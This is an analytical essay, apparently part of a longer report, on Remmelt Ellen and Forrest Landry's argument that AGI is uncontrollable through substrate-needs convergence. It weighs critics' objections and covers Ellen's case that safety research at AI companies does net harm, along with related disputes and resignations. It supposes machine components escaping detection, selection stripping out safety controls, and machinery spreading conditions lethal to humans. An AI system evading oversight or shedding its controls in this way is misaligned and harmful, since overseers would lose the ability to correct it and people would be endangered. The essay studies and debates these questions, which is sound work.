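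The arguments came from Forrest Landry, whom Ellen calls a mentor and a commenter describes as a systems theorist and philosopher of design. Ellen credits Landry with all the technical reasoning in a long post on whether the control problem is solvable, and claims only to have made it easier to follow. According to Ellen, Landry spent years looking for an ethics that people could build into machines, but gave up after concluding that nobody could implement it. During the sixth AI Safety Camp, Ellen and Landry debated another researcher in the comments on a shared document about whether a superintelligence could control the evolutionary pressures acting on it.

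### Substrate-needs convergence

Ellen sets out the argument for substrate-needs convergence in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. A substrate is the physical material something is made of. Ellen contrasts this argument with the better-known instrumental convergence, in which AIs with very different goals all seek things like computing power because these help with almost any goal. Substrate-needs convergence does not depend on what the AI is trying to achieve. It concerns AGI that no longer needs humans to maintain it. Hardware wears out, so such an AGI would have to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make its replacement parts.

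Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped edit, adds that the argument makes no assumption about the speed of takeoff or about whether there is one AGI or many. The dispute over Yudkowsky's picture therefore does not affect it. The reasoning has four steps:

1. No control system can detect and correct most of the physical effects that the AGI's parts have on their surroundings.
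2. Some of the uncorrected effects help the parts that caused them to last longer or to multiply.
3. Those parts become more common, whatever goals the designers gave the AGI.
4. The conditions that the parts need are lethal to organic life, and the machinery spreads those conditions until humans die out.

**Limits to control.** To control its effects, an AGI has to sense its surroundings, model them, simulate what will happen, compare the result with a target and act to correct it. Each stage loses something, because sensors pick up only part of what is going on and models simplify it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), an analysis of what it means to be in control, accepts that no system can counter every possible variation in its environment, and concludes that being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component at all times. A driver, for example, controls a car without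 controlling the air that flows around it. The first step of the argument, that control is incomplete, is therefore true but does not by itself show that AGI is unsafe. Ellen also grants that all control is incomplete, and asks whether as much control is possible as is needed.

The variation comes from newly learned code, new hardware, new connections between existing parts, and random errors. Ellen compares the process to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat and becomes the next host, even though the rat is far more capable than the parasite. Ellen says the analogy is imperfect in a way that makes matters worse. Toxoplasma harms the rat, but a variant that helps the machinery grow does its host no harm, so the host has no evolutionary reason to suppress it. Selection would instead remove safety controls that hold back growth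 for the sake of humans, because those controls are a burden.

Selection could be fast enough to matter. Suppose one part in a million is a variant that multiplies 1% faster per generation than the others. If nothing removes it, the variant will make up half the population after about 1,390 generations, or 116 years if a generation takes a month. Ellen expects hardware to reproduce in days to months, and reports Landry's estimate that selection would cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years. But if inspections remove 2% of the variant's copies in each generation, its share shrinks, because 1.01 × 0.98 is less than 1.

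Ellen answers that inspections remove the variants they can detect and leave the others to spread. The argument then depends on harmful variants escaping detection for a very long time. This is a strong assumption, because a variant that is changing the whole planet should get easier to notice as it spreads, although by then it might be too late to reverse the damage.

To illustrate how conditions that suit machines can kill humans, Ellen notes that chip production needs temperatures above 1,400°C and computers run best when very cold, while human bodies need something near room temperature. Ellen calls this example misleading, because an AGI could measure and control temperature, and expects the danger to come from countless subtler conditions. A critic replied that semiconductor factories already exist and do not kill everyone inside, because people and automated systems notice errors and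 correct them. Ellen answered that today's factories depend on human workers and a human economy, which rules out designs that harm people too much. Machinery that maintained itself would not have this restraint. Petillo similarly argues that humans have a reason to stop short of ruining the environment, because they would die too, while an AGI on a different substrate would not die. This is a good reason to worry about self-sufficient machines, but it does not show that engineers could not design a replacement for the missing restraint.

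#### The step that carries the weight

Petillo divides the argument into eight premises and a conclusion. The fifth is that, to preserve its goals against evolution, an AGI would need more control than any system could have. Ellen agreed that this premise is the main crux. Without it, the argument shows only that an AGI would have to keep correcting errors. Petillo set out to show that the argument is plausible, and said that proving the fifth premise was "beyond the scope of this post".

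Ellen supports the premise by arguing that more intelligence requires more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs, while two thousand form 1,999,000. Evolution can act on any of these interactions, but a control system can model only some.

One of Petillo's own illustrations shows that the number of interactions does not determine whether a system can be predicted. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, yet engineers can predict its pressure because the movements average out. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in a simulation grow until the prediction is useless. Three bodies are harder to predict than a tank of gas, even though the tank has vastly more interactions. The argument about AGI therefore depends on whether errors cancel or grow, and whether an AGI could arrange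 its factories and surroundings so that they mostly cancel. Ellen and Petillo give reasons to doubt that it could, but no general reason why this would be impossible.

### Could the machines hold back?

Some critics proposed ways for an AGI to avoid the outcome. One pointed out that machines do not have to stay on Earth when they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to leave for another island. A population cannot decide to leave without something to coordinate it, and any machines that stayed behind would keep using the Earth's resources. The comparison is fair if the AGI has already become an uncoordinated population, but an AGI that can still coordinate its parts can send its industry elsewhere. Ellen's reply therefore relies on the fifth premise again.

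Another critic argued that an aligned superintelligence (one that wants what humans want) would foresee the problem. It could have many copies of itself check one another's software and shut down any that had become corrupted, or it could move to a different substrate. If nothing worked, it could spend far less than 500 years putting the world on a better course and then switch itself off. Ellen replied that correcting flipped bits is much simpler than correcting the effects of a whole industrial system, and that the critic had assumed the conclusion by starting with an aligned AGI.

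The first reply has some force, but the second does not answer this objection. Petillo's version is meant to hold even for an AGI that starts with goals compatible with human life. Such an AGI would for a time still have those goals and be able to act on the warning, and Landry's estimate allows that period to be long. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* made the same point with a story about a villager who learns that he is turning into a werewolf and acts to protect his neighbours while he still can. One reply was that an AGI that found alignment impossible might care about something else and carry on. That is possible, but it is a claim about what the AGI would want, and the argument was supposed to hold whatever the AGI wanted.

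Ellen's better answer was that nobody should bet all life on Earth on the chance that companies in a race will build an AGI that understands the argument and shuts itself down. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not show that a safe AGI is impossible.

A commenter called Mitchell gave human examples of lasting restraint. Parents toilet train their children, and most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for thousands of years. Ellen replied that children depend on their parents, that humans and cows need much the same environment, and that a few thousand years is short by the standards of evolution. Ellen also thought that virtually every part of the machine population would have to restrain itself, because a small group that didn't could keep growing. This is an important difference from human societies, which tolerate some rule-breakers, but the argument holds only if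 the restrained majority could not stop the rest.

Another counterexample is that engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups so that small errors cancel out. Ellen agreed, but said that backups work well in aeronautics because the code is not constantly changing, whereas an AGI would keep learning. Another reply cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight despite the company's and the regulator's controls. The accident shows that control sometimes fails, which the critics had not denied. Ellen's point about learning is stronger, because nobody has experience keeping a system safe while it redesigns itself and the industry that produces it.

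### Impossible, or only very hard?

Mitchell accepted that machines' physical needs would put pressure on their behaviour, and he thought the ecological perspective valuable, but he objected to the claim of logical necessity. He thought the argument described a plausible scenario, which might show that building AGI was unwise, and that calling the problem unsolvable weakened the case. Ellen answered that "practical unsolvability" would also be enough reason to restrict AI development. If so, Ellen does not need the impossibility claim to justify restrictions, and making it gives critics a claim that is easy to attack.

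Another critic compared Ellen's argument with one by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who also expects natural selection to favour dangerous AIs. Hendrycks thinks people can counter this pressure by designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining what AIs do and building institutions that reward cooperation. The critic argued that if humans can change which systems spread, nobody can be 99% confident of extinction. Ellen replied that Hendrycks considers competition between whole agents but misses selection among their physical parts. That would make the problem broader, but Hendrycks's remedies might still reduce it.

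Critics were scathing about the lack of a proof that AGI cannot be controlled. One of them accused Ellen of claiming a proof based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Galois theory and Rice's theorem, and quoted Christiano as saying that most scientists would probably consider Landry's writing "crankery". Ellen denied claiming a mathematical proof and said the comparisons with Gödel and Galois were meant to convey the kind of reasoning involved. Ellen and Landry had switched from the word "proof" to "formal reasoning" because readers expected mathematics. Ellen thought Christiano had misread one statement of the conclusion and dismissed the whole project on that basis.

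Citing known results such as Rice's theorem is not enough to show that AGI cannot be controlled. Under Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But engineers can restrict themselves to programs that they know how to check. To apply the theorem to AGI, Ellen would have to show that no AGI can belong to such a checkable set, which is the disputed point.

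In *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators at AI Safety Camp, Ellen's team acknowledged that nobody had constructed a theorem in mathematical notation. Landry had formalised the reasoning in computer programs and precise analytical language, but other researchers could not readily check it. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who needed eight hours of conversation to grasp the model, proposed studying simple functions that turn strings of bits into other strings. A function is "hashy" if it mixes its input so thoroughly that a tiny change alters the output unpredictably. One function stands for the AGI and another for the controller that tries to keep the AGI's output acceptable. If the AGI function is hashy enough, a simpler controller may be unable to tell which inputs lead to harm. Even a theorem of this kind would not show how hashy a real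 AGI's effects on the world are, and designers would have good reason to make them less hashy.

The claims have since appeared in both bold and cautious versions. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the argument, calls it "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life. In June 2025 Ellen helped organise a three-day meeting at the University of Louisville with Landry, Sandberg and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its announcement, *Limits to Control workshop*, describes the idea that people can keep enough control over increasingly autonomous AI as "a hypothesis, calling for serious investigation". Sandberg planned a talk on theoretical limits to control and whether any of them "actually tell us anything". The reading list in *Limits to Control Workshop*, by the meeting's host, HΩ, includes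 a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, marked as forthcoming. *Limits to Control*, a LessWrong page that Ellen edited in July 2025, lists impossibility theorems among the things the new field aims to "discover and verify".

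## Why does Ellen oppose safety research at AI companies, and who disagrees?

If nobody can keep AGI safe, researchers who join an AI company to make it safe are wasting their time. Ellen goes further in a February 2024 post, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, which argues that a technical safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does more harm than good in expectation. The post briefly lists four reasons, and Ellen did most of the arguing in replies to commenters.

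### The four reasons

The first item on the list is what Ellen calls interactive complexity. Safety researchers look for general methods of containing what models do, while other engineers at the same company make the models more complex and connect them to more outside systems. If the number of interactions quadruples each year while the number a safety team can check only doubles, a team that could check everything at the start can check half after one year and an eighth after three. Ellen accepts that safety research makes a big difference to small models with a specific use and specific users, but thinks it cannot keep up with general-purpose models, which fall somewhere between those small models and AGI, at the rate companies are scaling them.

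Ellen also argues that safety work is hard to separate from work on capabilities, meaning what a model can do. One reason is that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours describes this as an alignment technique that has arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall.

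The other route is infohazards, findings that are dangerous to spread. Someone who studies how a model might gain a dangerous ability may give other researchers the idea to build it. A commenter doubted that this matters much, since several people are usually close to any discovery. Ellen thought a specialist in capability risks could well find mechanisms that others had missed. But if the commenter is right, the only harm is that others make the discovery a little sooner.

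The third reason is that companies change under competitive pressure. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research that Google could sell, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can assign safety researchers work they never signed up for and fire anyone who refuses. Ellen had heard, through a chain of acquaintances, that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini model, but could not confirm it. Ellen adds that working long hours among well-paid colleagues is bad for a researcher's judgement about safety.

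Finally, Ellen accuses the companies of safety-washing. A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

### Harmful, or only useless?

One commenter thought that complexity and competitive pressure might make a safety job less valuable but could hardly make it harmful. Ellen agreed that complexity alone only pushes the benefit towards zero. Ellen's argument that the work does harm relied mainly on the difference between how safe a company is and how safe it looks.

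An AI company depends on investors, customers and regulators. DeepMind, for example, lost $649 million in 2019 and needed Google to cover the loss. If these outsiders thought the technology was unsafe, they could restrict it, and Ellen expects restrictions to do much more good than trying to make a general-purpose system safe afterwards. A safety team reassures these outsiders, so they are less likely to restrict the technology.

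A safety researcher's work at an AI company may remove some risk, but it may also add risk by persuading outsiders to let the company carry on. The work is harmful if it adds more risk than it removes. If control is intractable, as Ellen believes, the work removes almost no risk, so even a small added risk makes it harmful. Without that assumption, judging the work requires estimates of both risks, which neither Ellen nor the commenter tried to make.

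Most of the post therefore doesn't depend on substrate-needs convergence, or on any claim that AGI is uncontrollable. If AGI is controllable, companies can still sell products based on alignment research, reassign their staff and advertise their safety teams, but Ellen could no longer be confident that these harms outweigh the benefits.

The commenter accepted that the conclusion followed from Ellen's premise but doubted the premise. Imperfect techniques might work long enough for AI systems to take over crucial safety research. A team that monitored dangerous capabilities well might alarm outsiders instead of reassuring them, although Ellen suspected that companies would use such a team as marketing. The commenter also doubted that investors or regulators can tell a good safety team from a mediocre one. Ellen called this a fair argument and promised to think about it. The argument is a serious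 problem for Ellen's advice to individuals, because if a mediocre team reassures people just as well, a talented researcher who joins adds to *a* and hardly changes *b*.

Another commenter asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen would welcome employees who limited a system's uses and users, as engineers do in other industries. But where the safety role is mostly for show, Ellen would prefer that the companies hire no one and openly admit they are scaling recklessly, though Ellen did not expect them to. The realistic alternative is a company with a weaker safety team and the same advertising, which is harder to prefer.

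Others thought safety-minded staff do good just by working at an AI company. One commenter argued that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so persuasive people who take the danger seriously will change what their colleagues think. This commenter even favoured taking capabilities jobs, because a worried engineer is harder to dismiss than someone whose whole job is safety. Ellen replied that employees defer to authority and copy one another, and may keep working even if they believe their company is adding to the risk of extinction.

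Ellen said that employees blowing the whistle on engineering malpractice would be a reason for hope, but in 2024 knew of nobody who had done so. A commenter answered that there was nothing to reveal, since everyone knew what the companies were trying to build and current models could not threaten humanity. Ellen wanted employees to disclose present harms, such as the use of copyrighted books in training data, so that lawsuits could restrain the companies before they became too powerful.

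### The dispute over the job board

In the 2021 post, Ellen criticised 80,000 Hours for overlooking its effect on the EA community. Ellen later criticised its job board, which listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in IT support and product engineering, as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems. About nine months before the February 2024 post, Ellen wrote to 80,000 Hours staff that the companies were racing each other and that applicants got no warning. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineer on a human data team, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had when first advertised.

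Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied to the February post that the organisation disagreed with Ellen and thought a job at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". It had published an article on the arguments for and against. Ellen asked how many applicants read that article before clicking through to a vacancy, and objected to its suggestion that a cautious company might reduce risk by moving faster than reckless ones, because staff at three competing companies could all tell themselves the same thing.

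Someone asked why it would be worse for an effective altruist to take such a job than for anyone else. Ellen answered that the decision is not only an individual one, and that if 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these companies, a whole community would notice that something was wrong. "I'd rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs," Ellen wrote. The strategy is coherent, but it gives up some safety inside the companies now in exchange for political pressure that may never come.

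Raemon (2024) also objected to the listings. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, published in July 2024, Raemon accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, but thought the case for also dropping Anthropic was less clear. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety. The board now listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs, and its entries for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic linked to the article on working at AI companies. Ellen had asked for such a link in February. Barnes kept the safety jobs because he thought people could do important work at a company whose mission he disagreed with. He would reconsider listing a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year.

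One critic questioned whom the remaining listings help, arguing that OpenAI is so well known that anyone who learns of its vacancies only from a job board is unlikely to make it safer, while a listing may persuade someone who was hesitating. Barnes denied that a listing is an endorsement but accepted that readers might take it as one.

80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler (2024) then updated the article, explaining that events since 2023 had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. Its verdict, which still stands, is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours says most roles at these companies mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems, and recommends avoiding them unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It still counts some jobs in alignment, governance and information security among the most valuable anywhere, and tells people who take them to be ready to quit.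 This is much closer to Ellen's view than Hilton's reply was, at least on non-safety roles.

80,000 Hours also rejects the common defence of harmful jobs that somebody else would do them anyway. A company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so turning the job down makes a difference. If Ellen is right that the work is harmful, this reasoning counts against taking the job.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board increased its focus on AI by no longer listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It made the change because its manager thought AI could plausibly transform the world within five years (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). The announcement didn't change listings at AI companies. Each side can argue that its advice matters more if there is less time left.

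### From argument to activism

Ellen coordinates the Stop/Pause area at AI Safety Camp, for projects that try to halt or restrict AI development. Ellen made the case for this work in August 2024 in *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*. At the time, the camp's two other coordinators were still supporting technical projects. Ellen had also supported such projects in the past, including teams working in 2021 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

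The change of direction may have cost the camp funding. One potential donor thought stopping AI was a reasonable aim but declined to fund the camp, mainly because Ellen's views seemed to have become too extreme. Another commenter thought the camp's strong record should have counted for more.

In 2024 Ellen also defended the activist group Stop AI when it barricaded OpenAI. A sympathetic commenter asked Ellen not to tie the group to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely, because even natural allies in the campaign group PauseAI would have to distance themselves from it. Ellen argued that a logical argument has no middle ground, and that if its premises are true and its steps are valid, people should accept the conclusion however extreme it sounds.

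That is correct, but the argument alone can't justify more confidence in its conclusion than in all its premises being true together. Petillo's version has eight premises. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 43% chance that all eight were true. For that chance to reach 99%, each premise would need to be about 99.9% certain. Humanity might die out for other reasons, but the commenter's tactical advice was sound, since people can support a halt even if they think the risk is much lower.

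#### The essay on Anthropic

In September 2025 Remmelt Ellen published a long essay calling Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". Ellen applies the argument about perceived safety to Anthropic's history and acknowledges that the essay is one-sided. Dario Amodei, an Anthropic founder, had earlier helped lead OpenAI's work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ellen argues that this work started the race to build large language models, and that the founders then joined the race with their own company.

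Ellen disputes the usual defence that somebody else would have built these models soon anyway. Relying on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, Ellen says that Google had invented the underlying technique, but its leaders did not commit to it until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

Another defence is that advancing early and gradually may be safer than waiting. If researchers hold back while chips keep improving, the resulting "hardware overhang" could let a later developer scale up very suddenly. Ellen objects that scaling early also makes manufacturers produce more chips. This weakens the defence but doesn't refute it, because chips would have improved somewhat anyway.

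The essay also criticises Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic at first declined to support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and wanted the state to act after a company caused harm instead of enforcing standards beforehand. Ellen thinks the company used its own voluntary safety policy to put off binding rules. 80,000 Hours credits the same policy with prompting OpenAI and DeepMind to write similar ones. Both could be true, and whether the policy did good depends on whether stricter laws would have passed without it.

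An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. They had written down personal conditions for quitting, such as a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy, and said none had been met. But they gave few details, and much of the evidence was not public. An early investor accepted that funding an AI company while worrying about AI could fairly be criticized, but thought the founders would easily have found the money elsewhere.

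Another objection started from Ellen's own figure of more than $600 billion a year invested in AI, against less than $0.2 billion spent on safety. A commenter argued that alignment researchers can easily double safety spending but can hardly affect total investment, so their work shouldn't trouble them. The comparison also helps Ellen, because if a reputation for safety raised total investment by just 0.1%, that would add $600 million, or three times the whole safety budget. Another commenter asked how a slowdown at Anthropic would lead to a global stop, which is harder for Ellen to answer.

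In a March 2026 post, Ellen took up a version of this problem, asking "If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?" Ellen also publicised a fundraiser for the camp's twelfth edition that month. In April, Ellen publicised a New Yorker investigation into whether OpenAI's leaders can be trusted, and people connected to the camp held an online AI safety "unconference". Ellen had earlier publicised hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind. In December 2025, Ellen publicised a journalist's inquiry into a Stop AI organiser who broke a commitment to nonviolence and left the group.

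### What company staff did in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic amended a core safety principle amid growing competition, as one would expect from Ellen's argument about competitive pressure. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. This fits the charge of safety-washing, but if Anthropic can drop the veneer and carry on, outsiders' permission for its work may depend less on appearing safe than Ellen thinks.

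In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Ellen had predicted that such people would go along with their employers. Coxon did so for three years, then resigned and criticized them publicly, which is what commenters in 2024 had hoped a worried insider would do.

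Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans. Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. This statement from a senior safety researcher is hard to call reassurance, though it may make Anthropic look more honest than its rivals.

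Before Coxon's warning, several senior safety staff quit OpenAI in spring 2024 and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never provided it, and the company closed the team after they left. 80,000 Hours took this as a sign that OpenAI was investing less in safety than many people had thought. The team's treatment supports Ellen's doubts about safety work under competitive pressure. But the resignations also made OpenAI look less safe, whereas Ellen expects a safety team to make its company look safer.

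After years of safety research, Coxon and Hubinger still feared that AI could kill vast numbers of people, which fits Ellen's doubt that such research can keep up. But both also gave outsiders reasons to restrict AI, whereas Ellen had expected safety work to make restrictions less likely. The case for having worried people inside the companies will look much stronger if governments or the companies act on these warnings, but if the companies ignore them, Ellen can reply that the warnings changed nothing.
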